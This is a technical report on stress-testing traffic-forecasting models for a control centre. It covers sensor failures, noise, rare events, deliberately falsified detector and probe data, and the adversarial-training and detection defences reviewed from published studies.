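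Accuracy also depends on the forecast horizon. With a tenth of the PEMS04 data missing, D2STGNN's error is 0.430 at five minutes ahead and 1.098 at an hour. Trafformer's average error over the hour is much lower, but its error at five minutes is 0.515, higher than D2STGNN's.

### How far to trust the breakdown points

A ranking of these models on complete data can reverse after a modest loss of data. This main finding is well supported for the models tested, but the exact percentages are much less likely to apply in other settings.

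Four models are too few to establish a general trade-off between accuracy and robustness. The study reports correlations of about −0.65 between a model's error on complete data and its degradation, but with four points, a correlation at least that strong would appear by chance about a third of the time. Mamba4Traffic is also a counterexample, since it was nearly the most accurate model and the last to break down. The group that ran the study also developed Mamba4Traffic, so an independent repeat would be useful. The group has published its code and trained models.

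Random selection scatters the outages unrealistically. If 30 of the centre's 300 detectors fail at random, the chance of losing two or more of the five motorway detectors is about 8 percent, and of losing all five about one in 137,000. Three random selections would almost certainly not test the loss of all five, which one cut cable could cause. The researchers acknowledge that real outages cluster and leave testing clustered outages for later work.

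Zero-filling is an especially harsh test of speed forecasts. The models receive standardised inputs, so a raw zero becomes −μ/σ, where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. For PEMS04 speeds that is −63.44 ÷ 8.25, or 7.7 standard deviations below average. The slowest speed in the dataset is 3 mph, so the training data contain no such value. For flow, a zero is only 1.3 standard deviations below average. This difference may explain why speed forecasts degrade most in DCRNN and Mamba4Traffic. A control centre that fills gaps in another way will get different breakdown points from the same model, so it should test the filling software and the forecaster together.

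Another problem is that the average includes forecasts for the dead detectors themselves. Mamba4Traffic's error on PEMS04 is 0.167 with nothing missing and 1.721 with everything missing. If losing a detector ruined only that detector's forecast, a 10 percent loss would give

0.9 × 0.167 + 0.1 × 1.721 = 0.322

The measured value is 0.320. The match is also close at 50 percent loss (0.944 calculated, 0.949 measured). For D2STGNN, the same calculation gives 1.340 at 30 percent loss, but the measured error is 2.177. This suggests that missing data probably worsen D2STGNN's forecasts at working detectors too, while in Mamba4Traffic the harm may stay mostly at the failed detectors. Averages can't prove this, because a recovery at failed detectors could hide some harm at working ones, so the centre should score the two groups separately.

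Finally, the study treats 10 percent sensor loss as the limit of normal operation, and its weighted scores give little importance to greater losses. It bases this limit on the US rule that traveller information must have a designed availability of 90 percent, but that rule covers the information a state reports, not its detectors. A state could lose a third of its detectors and still report travel times from probe data. California has recorded losses well above 10 percent, so a centre should weight its test results using its own outage log.

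### Noise, stuck sensors and other corrupted readings

Random noise is usually easier to tolerate than a persistent error of the same size. If a detector's readings vary around the true speed with a standard deviation of 3 mph, the average of 12 independent readings has a standard deviation of 3 ÷ √12, or about 0.9 mph. If the detector has drifted by 3 mph, the average is off by the full 3 mph.

In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of error and six others: weakened signals, spikes, stretched time, compressed time, stuck sensors and missing data. One of their four datasets, Traffic, contains hourly occupancy from 862 motorway sensors in the San Francisco Bay Area. They corrupted the inputs but kept the true future values as targets. They then divided the mean squared error under each fault by the error on clean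 data, so a result of 2 means that the fault doubled the error.

At its strongest setting, Gaussian noise (random variation that follows a bell curve) has a standard deviation equal to that of the data and affects up to half of the sensors. On PEMS04, that would be about 8 mph, far more than a working loop detector produces. Noise did the most damage on the air-quality and wind-turbine datasets, where the models predict a single quantity. On Traffic, where they predict all 862 series, stuck sensors and missing data did more harm than noise. A control centre that tests only with added noise, which is easy to generate, could therefore miss the faults that most harm its predictions.

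The models again ranked differently on clean data and under faults. PatchTST, a transformer that forecasts each series from its own history, had the lowest clean error on the Traffic dataset but degraded the second most. ModernTCN, a convolutional model, had a higher clean error than PatchTST (0.575 against 0.453) but a lower error under its worst fault. Chronos-2, a large general-purpose forecasting model used without training on local data, degraded the most.

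Some remedies also made models more sensitive to faults. Reversible instance normalisation, which rescales each input window by its own average and spread, lowered the average clean error on Traffic by 0.063 but raised the error under the worst fault by 0.071. Adversarial training, which trains a model on deliberately perturbed inputs, reduced the absolute error there but made the model relatively more sensitive to faults. Training on a separate set of simulated faults, however, reduced degradation on Traffic in all three repeats. Averaging several models was the most consistent way to lower the error.

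These results have limited bearing on a five-minute control decision. The Traffic forecasts run 96 hours ahead from hourly data. Each score averages over mild and severe faults, so it does not show worst-case performance, and the benchmark applies only one fault at a time. Windmann and colleagues state that its scores "cannot certify safety or determine operating limits", and they recommend testing a model on faults recorded in the system where it will run. The eight fault definitions are a good starting list for a supplier's test, and the centre can set its own severities.

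### Filling gaps, training with gaps, or completing them inside the model

A centre that knows a detector has failed has three broad options. It can estimate the missing readings before they reach the forecaster (*imputation*). It can hide random detectors during training so that the model learns to predict without them. Or it can let the model estimate an internal representation of the missing detector from the other detectors.

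The simplest form of imputation inserts a fixed value, and the resulting error depends on the value chosen. Suppose the third motorway detector fails while traffic on its mile is moving at 20 mph and traffic on the other four miles is moving at 60 mph. The true travel time is 7 minutes. If the software inserts a normal speed of 63 mph and the forecaster accepts it, the predicted time is just under 5 minutes and the sign stays blank. If the software inserts a zero while traffic is flowing freely, the forecaster may predict a jam and divert drivers from a clear road. Finding both errors requires tests in both slow and free-flowing traffic.

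Shabanpour, Khademi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Channel Completion for Forecasting in Sensor Networks with Failed Detectors*, compared several ways of handling failed detectors on the PEMS03, PEMS04 and PEMS08 datasets. They kept half of each network's detectors working, switched off up to all of the other half, and scored forecasts only for working detectors. Their base model pools information from all detectors into one shared summary and sends it back to each. The baseline was PatchTST, whose forecasts for a detector are unaffected by failures at other detectors. The table shows the percentage by which the pooled model's mean squared error is below PatchTST's for forecasts four hours ahead.

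| Condition | PEMS03 | PEMS04 | PEMS08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All detectors working | 42.9 | 62.8 | 39.2 |
| Half dead, filled with each detector's average | −7.4 | 35.8 | 29.1 |
| Half dead, readings estimated from working detectors | about 34 | about 49 | not reported |
| Half dead, completed inside the model | 42.0 | 63.6 | 49.0 |

The third row is calculated from the reported error reductions. In that row, ridge regression, a simple linear model that can also forecast a single sensor, reconstructs each failed detector's readings from those of the working detectors. On both networks, this recovers a good part of the accuracy lost when missing readings are filled with averages, and filling them in inside the prediction model recovers more.

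On PEMS03, the unrepaired model became worse than PatchTST even at working detectors, which is direct evidence that a fault can spread through a forecaster to healthy locations. At the one-hour horizon that most traffic forecasters use, however, pooling data across detectors had a smaller advantage to begin with. On PEMS03, that advantage was 11.7 percent with all detectors working, and it became a disadvantage of 8.6 percent with half of them dead. An agency with frequent outages could reasonably give up the 11.7 percent advantage and use a separate model for each detector.

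The evidence on masked training is weaker. When Shabanpour and colleagues turned off the completion step in their trained model, errors rose by 31 to 38 percent with half the network dead, and they conclude that masked training alone does not give the benefit. But they had trained the model on completed representations, and turning completion off gave it average-filled ones that it had not been trained on. A fair comparison would train a second model with average-filled gaps from the start. Windmann and colleagues' result for training on simulated faults suggests that such a model could do better than the ablation implies.

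On PEMS08, the completed model's error was about 15 percent lower with half the detectors failed than with all of them working. This result in the table is suspect because losing data should not improve predictions. The averages come from only two training runs per configuration, so a centre should repeat the test on its own network before relying on figures this favourable.

Completion also requires a correct list of dead detectors. Shabanpour and colleagues assume that the monitoring system supplies one, which is reasonable for detectors that stop transmitting. A detector stuck at 60 mph still transmits, so it would not be on the list and the model would treat its readings as real. Finding such faults during operation is a separate task. The centre also cannot score predictions only at healthy detectors, as this study does, because the diversion sign needs a travel time for all five miles,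 including the mile whose detector has died.

Short gaps are easier to fill. Completion had 47 percent less error than repeating the last reading when a detector had no data for the whole input window, but only 9 percent less when three-quarters of the window was available. For an outage of a few minutes, repeating the last reading may be good enough if the software stops before that reading is out of date. Caltrans is also building a model to fill gaps in its data and expects to finish the project in November 2026.

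### Why standard test sets say little about unusual days

A forecaster can also fail when every detector works, because traffic during a crash, a closure or a snowstorm can differ from the traffic in its training data (distribution shift). Standard benchmarks contain few such events because they are short. PEMS04 covers 59 days, and researchers usually train on the first 60 percent and test on the last 20 percent, as *Addressing Spatial Indistinguishability in Spatiotemporal Prediction via Optimal Transport-Guided Masking* (2026) does. The model therefore trains on 35 days of one winter and is tested on about 12 days in late February 2018.

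Data cleaning can remove more of the difficult hours. *Sequential auditing of connected forecast errors under partial observations* (2026), a study that uses METR-LA, treats zero speeds as missing and leaves out 60 hours with no valid readings. *RiskTraf* (2026) describes a new set of PeMS benchmarks that keeps only detectors with original records of speed, flow and occupancy, because some existing releases substitute other data for missing variables. Both choices are sensible for comparing models, but a control centre can't leave out the hours when its data disappear or keep only its best detectors.

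*A Critical Audit of Spatiotemporal Forecasting Benchmark Datasets and Models* (Martin, Heilig and colleagues, 2026) examined what the benchmarks reward by measuring how strongly each detector's reading correlates with its own past, and how much its neighbours' past adds once its own is known. In all six traffic datasets, a detector's own history dominated and its neighbours' history added fairly little.

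Martin and colleagues then gave a linear model the previous 12 readings from one detector and a daily traffic profile. On PEMS04 its MAE was 22.0 vehicles per five minutes, against 18.3 for the best graph network. Without the daily profile it was 27.8, so a weak baseline would have made the graph network's advantage look much larger. Across the six datasets, the tuned linear model's error was about 19 to 36 percent higher than the best result, so using neighbouring detectors and more flexible models helps moderately. They also trained graph networks to correct the linear model's errors. In their results, these combinations were ahead on only two of the four flow datasets, although they say the combinations consistently beat the other models.

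The audit did not score incidents separately, though a graph should help most during incidents. A crash two miles ahead doesn't appear in a detector's own history until the queue reaches that detector. Anticipating the queue adds little to a model's score on a benchmark made up mainly of ordinary days.

In the audit's simulated data, graph networks did worse as the detectors became less alike. The traffic benchmarks contain only motorway detectors, which mostly resemble one another, but the centre also has detectors on a road with signals. A model's score on motorway data may not indicate how well it will perform on that road.

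### Scoring congestion and incidents separately

*Do Time Series Foundation Model Benchmarks Hide Regime-Dependent Failures?* (2026) is one of the few studies to split errors by traffic condition. It reports MAE by speed range for the 50 most congestion-prone sensors in each of METR-LA and PEMS-BAY. Speeds at these sensors cluster around 18 mph and 65 mph, with few readings between 30 and 40 mph.

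When traffic speeds fall into two clusters, a forecaster trained to minimise MAE may never predict the less common one. Suppose that, given the same recent readings, traffic an hour later runs at 65 mph on 70 percent of days and 18 mph on the other 30 percent. Always predicting 65 mph gives an MAE of 0.3 × 47 = 14.1 mph, while always predicting the average, 50.9 mph, gives 19.7 mph. The forecast with the lowest MAE is 65 mph every day, even though a jam occurs on nearly one day in three. An agency that wants warning of jams needs the probability of a jam as well as a single speed forecast.

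Splitting by speed is an improvement, but it groups crashes with ordinary rush hours, which a forecaster may predict well. Published scores for incidents alone are hard to find, so for now an agency has to produce them itself. Even for *SIMBAD* (2026), a forecaster designed for traffic that departs from its usual cycle, the main evaluation averages errors over whole test sets and all horizons. Bahi lists forecasting during non-recurring events and moving a model between cities among the field's open problems.

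Each kind of event changes the data in its own way:

| Event | What changes | What the test should include |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | Capacity drops within minutes and a queue grows upstream | Crashes at different places and times of day, including quiet hours |
| Closure | Flow falls to a true zero and other roads fill | True zeros kept in the data, and checks that software does not replace them with normal traffic |
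| Severe weather | Speeds fall everywhere at once without a queue | Whole storms, with some detectors also switched off |
| Evacuation | Heavy flow in one direction at an unusual hour, perhaps with lanes reversed | Records from other agencies, or simulation |
| Changed sensor network | Detectors disappear, move or have new calibration | Weeks before and after past roadworks, and detectors the model has not seen |

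The closure row involves both sensor failure and unusual traffic. If the software treats every zero as a missing reading, a closed road looks like a set of failed detectors, and a good imputation method will fill in plausible traffic values for it. Storms and roadworks also disable detectors while changing the traffic, so tests that cover each problem separately would be too easy to pass.

### How to hold out rare events

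An ordinary average hides these events because they take up so little time. Suppose, as an illustration, that the motorway section has 40 crashes a year and each disturbs traffic for 90 minutes. That is 720 five-minute steps out of 105,120, or 0.7 percent. If the corridor error is 3 mph normally and 25 mph during crashes, the yearly average is 3.15 mph. The following procedure keeps the crashes visible:

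1. **List the events from independent records.** Police reports, closure logs, weather warnings and roadwork schedules will include events that the detectors missed. A list made from sudden drops in speed would leave out the stopped car on a quiet road.
2. **Mark where and when each event mattered.** Start before the first report, since someone may have phoned late, and continue until traffic recovers. Include the upstream sections and the alternative road.
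3. **Keep each event whole.** One training example covers 24 steps, an hour of input and an hour of output, and the next example shares 23 of them. If software assigns examples to training and testing at random, the model will train on most of the crash that it later has to predict. Put the full event in the test set, with at least two hours on either side.
4. **Hold out some event types completely.** Train one version of the model with crashes but no closures, then test it on closures. This gives some idea of how it handles a situation that nobody anticipated.
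5. **Score by event.** Count the events in which the forecast broke a requirement, and report the worst one. Otherwise a single six-hour closure counts for as much as a dozen half-hour crashes.
6. **Compare with simple forecasts.** Run the latest reading and the historical average on the same events. After a crash, "the next five minutes will be like the last five" may be better than a learned expectation that traffic will recover.

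The final test should also use a later period than the training data, so that gradual changes in travel show up as well.

The number of events limits what the centre can claim. If the forecaster meets its requirement in all 30 independent held-out closures, its true failure rate could still be almost 10 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Showing at the same confidence that the rate is below 1 percent would take about 300 closures without a failure, which may be more than the centre has ever had. The centre could also use records from similar roads, though each of those events would be weaker evidence about its own roads.

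The centre may have no examples of evacuations. Simulation can expose a bad response, but a good result depends on assumptions about how frightened people drive. The centre therefore does not let the sign use the forecast while an evacuation order is in force, and an operator sets the message from the closure list.

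## Testing against deliberately falsified traffic data

A control centre can test its prediction model against silent detectors, noise and storms by replaying records. An attacker, however, chooses false readings for their effect on the forecast, so the centre has to search for the most harmful ones. The search needs limits, because someone who could falsify the readings from all 300 of the illustrative centre's detectors could produce almost any forecast.

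### Writing the threat model

A *threat model* specifies what the adversary knows, observes, can alter and wants. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting Models* (Liu, Liu and Jiang, 2022) defines three levels of knowledge. In a *white-box* attack, the adversary has the model, its inputs and the true future traffic. In a *grey-box* attack, the adversary has the model and its inputs but not the future traffic. In a *black-box* attack, the adversary sees only inputs and outputs, or prepares the attack on a stand-in model (a *surrogate*).

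Zhang (2026), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting*, also requires a false reading to be a value that the sensor could report and to fit the readings around it, because software can easily reject an isolated, impossible value.

The table gives three illustrative threat models for the centre.

| | Resident of the alternative road | Intruder in the detector network | Insider with access to stored records |
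|---|---|---|---|
| Knows | That the sign responds to predicted delay | The road map and public research datasets, but not the model | The retraining schedule |
| Observes | A public traffic map | Live readings from 30 detectors | The whole archive |
| Can alter | Probe data on a few roads | The five motorway detectors and their neighbours | Past readings, before the next retraining |
| Wants | Drivers kept on a jammed motorway | A false diversion | A missed jam every Friday evening |
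| Limit on realism | Speeds that phones could report | Values that resemble a real slowdown | Values that pass the archive's range check |

The centre should score the test against the "wants" row. The intruder succeeds if the predicted motorway time exceeds 6 minutes while traffic is flowing freely, so the centre should count how often that happens. The resident succeeds if the forecast stays at or below 6 minutes during a real jam, so the centre needs a separate test with false high speeds.

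A white-box test gives the adversary more knowledge than the resident or the intruder would have. A forecaster that passes a thorough white-box test should also withstand less informed attackers who can alter the data in the same ways. A threat model does not estimate how likely an attack is, and few agencies will have enough recorded incidents to estimate it.

### Fake jams in navigation services

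Outsiders have already fed false probe data to a public navigation service. In *Exploiting Social Navigation*, Ben Sinai, Partush and colleagues (2014) used 15 simulated drivers to create a false jam in Waze on a university campus in Haifa. Waze replaced its suggested 3-minute route with a 4-minute one. The jam stayed on the map for about 20 minutes after the simulated drivers stopped.

In *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2015) found that a single simulated vehicle could create a false jam on an empty road. They confirmed this on 18 roads in five US states and British Columbia, and Waze automatically rerouted their test user around a false jam. They worked in the early hours and stopped if a real user came near, so they did not test a busy motorway. False reports have to outweigh honest ones, so quiet roads are the most exposed.

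On 1 February 2020, the artist Simon Weckert moved 99 second-hand phones along a street in a handcart. *Road Traffic Poisoning of Navigation Apps* (Raponi, Sciancalepore and colleagues, 2020) reports that Google Maps changed the road from green to red although there were no cars on it. The paper also describes the opposite attack, in which a jammed road looks clear and drivers join the queue.

These demonstrations changed what the services displayed as current traffic. They are good evidence that an outsider can supply false input, but they did not separately test how a machine-learning forecaster responds to it.

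There is little public evidence of what the providers did afterwards. Wang and colleagues passed their findings to the Waze team, and an app update in April 2016 stopped phones from reporting their location unless the user was driving. The researchers estimated that this cut a typical user's location data to about a tenth of its previous amount. Waze described the change in its documentation as a way to save energy. The update makes users harder to track, but Wang and colleagues wrote that there was still no practical solution to the problem of simulated devices.

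Researchers have proposed several countermeasures against falsified traffic data. Ben Sinai and colleagues suggested checking reported positions against mobile network data, and Wang and colleagues suggested placing more trust in phones that have been physically near other phones. Raponi and colleagues list six countermeasures, each with a drawback such as high cost or loss of privacy. None of the three papers documents a provider using any of these countermeasures against fake jams, and Weckert's experiment came almost four years after the Waze update. An agency that buys probe data should therefore ask the supplier which checks it runs and how those checks performed against false reports.

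### Bounded changes and adversarial training

Early research on attacking the forecaster itself borrowed its limit from image recognition, where an attacker may change each pixel only slightly. For traffic, the attacker's problem is:

max over δ of L( f(X + δ), Y )

subject to |δ| ≤ ε for every reading, with at most η detectors altered

X contains the true readings, δ the changes to them and Y the traffic that follows. L is the error over the whole network.

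Liu and colleagues applied this to Graph WaveNet, a graph network that learns some of its own links, using the PEMS-BAY speed data. When they altered 10 percent of the detectors, about 32 of 325, the network MAE roughly tripled, from 1.975 to 6.133 mph. On METR-LA it rose by only a quarter. Their headline figure of up to 67.8 percent degradation is the PEMS-BAY increase divided by the error after the attack, (6.133 − 1.975) ÷ 6.133, rather than by the original error.

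In the test, each reading could change by up to half of the full speed range. The paper describes these changes as imperceptible to people, but on a range of 0 to 80 mph the limit would be 40 mph, which an operator would notice on a graph. Choosing the detectors carefully added little, since falsifying randomly chosen ones still produced an error of 5.90 mph. A traffic centre therefore could not rely on protecting only its most influential detectors.

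The 2022 study also proves an upper bound on how far such an attack can shift the model's internal representation:

(shift)² ≤ (λβC)²ᴸ ε² η

C is the largest number of links at any detector, L here is the number of layers, and λ and β are model constants. With four links, four layers and both constants set to 1, the multiplier is 4⁸ = 65,536, which makes the bound too loose to serve as a safety limit.

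Adversarial training puts the attacker's search inside the forecaster's own training:

min over θ of [ max over allowed δ of L( f(X + δ; θ), Y ) ]

θ stands for the model's weights. The inner step searches for the allowed false readings that do most damage, and the outer step adjusts the weights to reduce that damage.

Liu, Zhang and Liu (2023), in *Robust Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting with Reinforced Dynamic Adversarial Training*, found that falsifying 80 percent of the detectors during training made it unstable, while 10 percent gave a more robust model. Their method, known as RDAT, repeats four steps:

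1. A second network, trained by trial and error, picks the 10 percent of detectors where false readings would do most harm.
2. A search finds harmful readings for those detectors.
3. The training software adjusts the forecaster's weights to reduce the resulting error.
4. A penalty keeps the forecasts made from false data close to the previous round's forecasts from true data, so that the model does not lose its resistance to earlier attacks.

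In tests with 20 percent of the PEMS-BAY detectors falsified at random, Graph WaveNet's MAE across the network was 6.42 mph without a defence and 2.02 mph with RDAT, an adversarial training method. Ordinary adversarial training reduced the error to 2.19 mph, so RDAT's extra steps contributed only a small part of the improvement. On clean data, the RDAT model's error was 1.80 mph. On the PEMS04 flow data, RDAT raised the clean-data error from 22.4 to 24.4 vehicles per five minutes.

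These results made adversarial training look close to a solution, but only for attacks within the ε limit and only when error is averaged across the road network, which can hide large errors at a few detectors. Forecasters trained this way still need to be tested with failed sensors. In *Multi-Grained Temporal-Spatial Graph Learning for Stable Traffic Flow Forecasting* (2025), adversarial training slightly improved a forecaster's resistance to random noise, but there was no significant evidence that it helped with missing data.

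### Attacking one corridor

Zhang re-examined this evidence in a single-author preprint dated 31 July 2026, which argues that the earlier threat models were both too generous and too easy to defend against. Few attackers could rewrite 20 percent of a city's sensors, and one who wants to influence traffic would target a particular route. The localized objective is:

max over δ of Σ ℓ( f(X + δ)ᵢ , Yᵢ ), summed over every detector i in T

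subject to δⱼ = 0 for every detector j outside A

T is the set of detectors whose forecasts the attacker wants to distort, A is the set of detectors that the attacker can alter, and ℓ is the error at one detector. The two sets need not overlap, because in a graph network a false reading at one detector can change the forecast at another. If T contains the detectors that a decision depends on, the MAE over T is the corridor error.

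Zhang's main attack has no ε limit. It searches for readings that push the forecast towards a jam. It penalises altering many readings, deviating from neighbouring detectors and changing values abruptly over time, so the falsified data resemble a real slowdown.

The tests used five forecasters: Graph WaveNet, STGCN, DCRNN, STTN and STAGGCN. All five combine information across the road graph, and STTN and STAGGCN also use attention, which lets the model weight some readings more than others. The target was always a connected corridor of five detectors. By default, the attacker could also alter readings from the corridor's immediate neighbours, so the attack needs access to more than five detectors.

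The table shows the corridor error under this attack, in mph for PEMS-BAY and METR-LA and in vehicles per five minutes for PeMS-D4 (also called PEMS04).

| Model and dataset | No defence | RDAT | Trained on the same attack | Same, with added detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph WaveNet, PEMS-BAY | 41.1 | 39.7 | 14.3 | 11.9 |
| Graph WaveNet, METR-LA | 30.5 | 28.5 | 29.3 | 26.6 |
| Graph WaveNet, PeMS-D4 | 61.5 | 77.2 | 36.5 | 32.2 |
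| STGCN, PEMS-BAY | 47.3 | 45.5 | 13.7 | 12.6 |
| STGCN, METR-LA | 29.7 | 33.0 | 26.4 | 26.4 |
| STGCN, PeMS-D4 | 64.8 | 65.9 | 26.6 | 19.9 |
| DCRNN, PEMS-BAY | 56.5 | 48.7 | 17.2 | 15.0 |
| DCRNN, METR-LA | 41.2 | 32.9 | 25.9 | 20.0 |
| DCRNN, PeMS-D4 | 102.5 | 74.7 | 26.2 | 24.2 |
| STTN, PEMS-BAY | 40.2 | 20.4 | 7.1 | 5.6 |
| STTN, METR-LA | 29.3 | 30.7 | 20.9 | 21.8 |
| STTN, PeMS-D4 | 36.9 | 13.6 | 17.5 | 17.2 |
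| STAGGCN, PEMS-BAY | 76.4 | 72.0 | 34.2 | 27.1 |
| STAGGCN, METR-LA | 105.0 | 97.2 | 59.3 | 50.0 |
| STAGGCN, PeMS-D4 | 137.2 | 145.0 | 32.8 | 32.4 |

For Graph WaveNet on PEMS-BAY, RDAT lowers the error by only 3 percent. Zhang explains that a forecaster can be trained to discount false readings that look like noise, but it cannot ignore readings that look like a jam without also ignoring real jams. Training on the same attack helps far more, with an error of 14.3 mph, but the defender must guess the attack's shape in advance.

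RDAT made the error worse in five of the 15 settings, but it halved STTN's error on PEMS-BAY, and on PeMS-D4 it gave STTN a lower error than either of the other defences. Zhang calls RDAT nearly useless here, which is too strong given these results.

A simple check would catch some of the largest errors. If traffic is moving at 65 mph, an error of 105 mph means a forecast of −40 or 170 mph, and any control centre could reject either. Limiting forecasts to possible speeds would reduce the undefended STAGGCN errors and might narrow the gaps between defences.

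The flow results may not apply to busier roads, because the corridor may carry unusually light traffic. Without an attack, Graph WaveNet's corridor error on PeMS-D4 is 6.2 vehicles per five minutes, compared with a network-wide error of 22.4 for the same model in the 2023 study.

### A detector for false readings

Zhang's defence, VetTraffic, adds a small network that looks for readings inconsistent with the traffic around them. "Detector" in the table's last column means this software, not a roadside sensor. It works in four steps:

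1. For each sensor, the software calculates how far the reading lies from the average of its upstream neighbours and from the average of its downstream neighbours.
2. It calculates how sharply the trend has changed over three readings: latest − 2 × previous + the one before.
3. The small network combines these numbers into a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
4. An adapter passes the score, the neighbours' average and the differences to the forecaster along with the original reading.

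Suppose the speeds at one of the centre's detectors are 60, 60 and then 30 mph. The change in trend is 30 − 2 × 60 + 60 = −30. For a steady decline of 60, 50 and 40 mph, it is 40 − 2 × 50 + 60 = 0. But if neighbouring detectors still read 60 mph, the last reading in either series is inconsistent with theirs. A real crash can produce the same mismatch for a few minutes, until the queue reaches the next detector.

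The forecaster keeps a suspicious reading rather than replacing it with an estimate, because an attacker may have falsified the neighbouring readings too. The adapter learns how far to shift the input. The forecaster has already been trained on the same attack, and its weights stay fixed while the detector and adapter are trained. The adapter initially changes nothing, so the forecasts start out the same as they would be without the defence.

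On PEMS-BAY, most of Graph WaveNet's gain comes from the comparisons with neighbouring sensors and over time. In a separate test, the corridor error was 14.2 mph without a detector, 13.8 mph with a plain detector and 11.8 mph with the physics-based one. On PeMS-D4, the plain detector did slightly better than the physics-based one.

The added detector lowered the error in 13 of the 15 settings. Both exceptions are on METR-LA, which Zhang describes as the noisiest of the three datasets. With STGCN, the adapter did not help on the validation data, so the training procedure kept the original model and the error stayed at 26.4 mph. With STTN, the error rose from 20.9 to 21.8 mph because the attacker could exploit the adapter. Noise alone cannot explain these exceptions, because the detector helped the other three models on the same dataset.

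Two of the 13 improvements, of 0.3 and 0.4 vehicles per five minutes, are also small enough that they could be due to chance. Zhang repeated the training for only three of the 15 settings, and the results for those varied by up to 0.4.

### Adaptive tests

Because a defence can look strong simply when the attacker ignores it, Zhang used *adaptive* attacks, in which the adversary has full knowledge of the detector and forecaster and designs false readings to get past both. When the attacker also tried to keep the suspicion score low, Graph WaveNet's error on PEMS-BAY rose from 11.9 to 13.6 mph. The error without the detector was 14.2 mph, so the attack removed most of the detector's benefit.

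Another test increased the number of steps in the attacker's search. The defended model's error rose from 5.1 mph after 10 steps to 23.8 mph after 80. Zhang treats this as evidence that the defence does more than obstruct the search. The 11.9 mph error from a 40-step attack is therefore not a worst case, and a centre should keep extending the search until the error levels off.

Attacks can also reach further than those used in training. When the attacker could alter sensors up to three links from the corridor, STGCN's error on PEMS-BAY rose from 12.6 to 32.8 mph with the added detector, and from 13.7 to 34.8 mph without it. Zhang concludes that detection generalises better than training on an attack. Detection still performed better in the wider attacks, but its margin for STGCN shrank as the attack's reach grew from two links to three. An error of 32.8 mph is also too large for the defence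 to be considered successful.

The detection software flagged 62 to 100 percent of attacks and none of the genuine readings in the slowest quarter of the data. This is encouraging, but many of those slow readings probably come from ordinary rush hours. A crash that has slowed traffic at one traffic sensor but not yet at the next is a harder case, and Zhang acknowledges that the software could flag a genuine event that resembles an attack. A centre should test the software on recorded crashes before trusting its warnings.

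### A false slowdown on five miles of motorway

Zhang's case study uses Graph WaveNet on PEMS-BAY. Traffic on the corridor is really moving at 68.1 mph. The attacker lowers the reported speeds from 68.7 to 58.6 mph, which looks like the start of ordinary congestion. Dividing five miles by each predicted speed gives the travel time:

| | Speed | Time for five miles | Increase over true time |
|---|---|---|---|
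| True traffic | 68.1 mph | 4.41 minutes | – |
| Forecast with no defence | 31 mph | 9.68 minutes | 120% |
| Forecast after training on the same attack | 53.9 mph | 5.57 minutes | 26% |
| Forecast with the added detector | 60.3 mph | 4.98 minutes | 13% |

The preprint's figure of 26 percent matches the 53.9 mph forecast. It does not describe the effect on an undefended model, where the predicted time more than doubles.

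The undefended forecaster turns a false 10 mph drop in the readings into a 37 mph drop in the forecast. A rule that simply repeated the latest reading would predict 58.6 mph, or a travel time of 5.12 minutes, which is better than the model trained on the attack and nearly as good as the one with the detector. The comparison favours the simple rule because the attacker designed the readings for Graph WaveNet. An attacker targeting the simple rule could produce a forecast of 31 mph by reporting 31 mph. Still, running a simple forecast alongside the complex one would have exposed this attack, since the two forecasts would have differed by almost 28 mph.

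### Would the defended forecasts meet the centre's limits?

Zhang describes a 26 percent increase as enough to trigger rerouting, but whether it is enough depends on the other road. At the illustrative centre, the sign diverts drivers when the predicted time exceeds 6 minutes. The undefended forecast of 9.68 minutes would trigger a false diversion, while both defended forecasts would leave the sign blank.

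The case study, however, starts from unusually fast traffic. At 68.1 mph, the forecast can be 18.1 mph too low before it reaches the centre's 50 mph threshold. At the centre's normal speed of 60 mph, the margin is only 10 mph. If the average defended error of 11.9 mph lowered all five forecasts equally from 60 mph, the predicted speed would be 48.1 mph and the predicted travel time 6.2 minutes, so the sign would divert drivers from a clear road. At 54.5 mph, the slowest speed at which the centre forbids a diversion, the margin is 4.5 mph, which is smaller than even the lowest defended speed error in the table, STTN's 5.6 mph.

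The flow forecasts are even further from meeting their limit. The centre allows the forecast for the alternative road to be at most 50 vehicles an hour too low. On PeMS-D4, Graph WaveNet's error under attack, with a defence in place, is 32.2 vehicles per five minutes, or 386 an hour. Its error without an attack is already about 74 an hour. These figures average errors in both directions, so they can't be compared exactly with a one-sided limit, but the gap is very large.

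The centre should report the share of attacks that change the sign and the smallest number of altered detectors needed to change it, because its requirement concerns the worst attack. It also needs results for attacks that fake free-flowing traffic, since Zhang's main attack only simulates jams, and false high speeds could keep drivers heading into a real queue.

The preprint tests several models and reports the exceptions, so it is strong enough evidence to reject network-wide adversarial scores as proof of safety. It is much weaker evidence for relying on VetTraffic. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiments independently, and the paper has at least one inconsistency. The text gives the largest improvement under the main attack as 6.7, but the table shows 9.3 for STAGGCN on METR-LA. On these results, the centre could not justify automatic diversion if an intruder could gain access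 to the motorway detectors and their neighbours.

### Poisoned training data and transfer between models

A forecasting model trained on falsified records can make bad predictions even from accurate live data. *Data Poisoning Attacks in Intelligent Transportation Systems*, by Wang, Wang and Ban, uses the term *data poisoning* both for this and for false data that affect real-time decisions. If a supplier claims "resistance to poisoning", an agency should ask which of the two problems the supplier tested.

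A small share of false records can be enough to corrupt a forecast if the attacker concentrates them. Suppose the illustrative centre retrains its forecaster on the latest eight weeks of data, and an insider falsifies one motorway detector's records from 5 to 6 pm every Friday. Only 8 of the detector's 1,344 hours are false, or 0.6 percent, but they include every example of the Friday rush hour at that detector. *Model-Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks against ITS Applications with Provable Convergence* (2025) cites attacks on traffic networks that alter only a small subset of the data. Its own experiment targets a different task, detecting lane changes from phone trajectories.

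A *backdoor* is a form of poisoning that is harder to find. The attacker plants a pattern in the training data, and the trained model forecasts normally until that pattern appears in the live readings. Good accuracy on ordinary test days therefore does not rule out a backdoor. A live attack can also accidentally poison the model if the centre stores the false readings and retrains on them.

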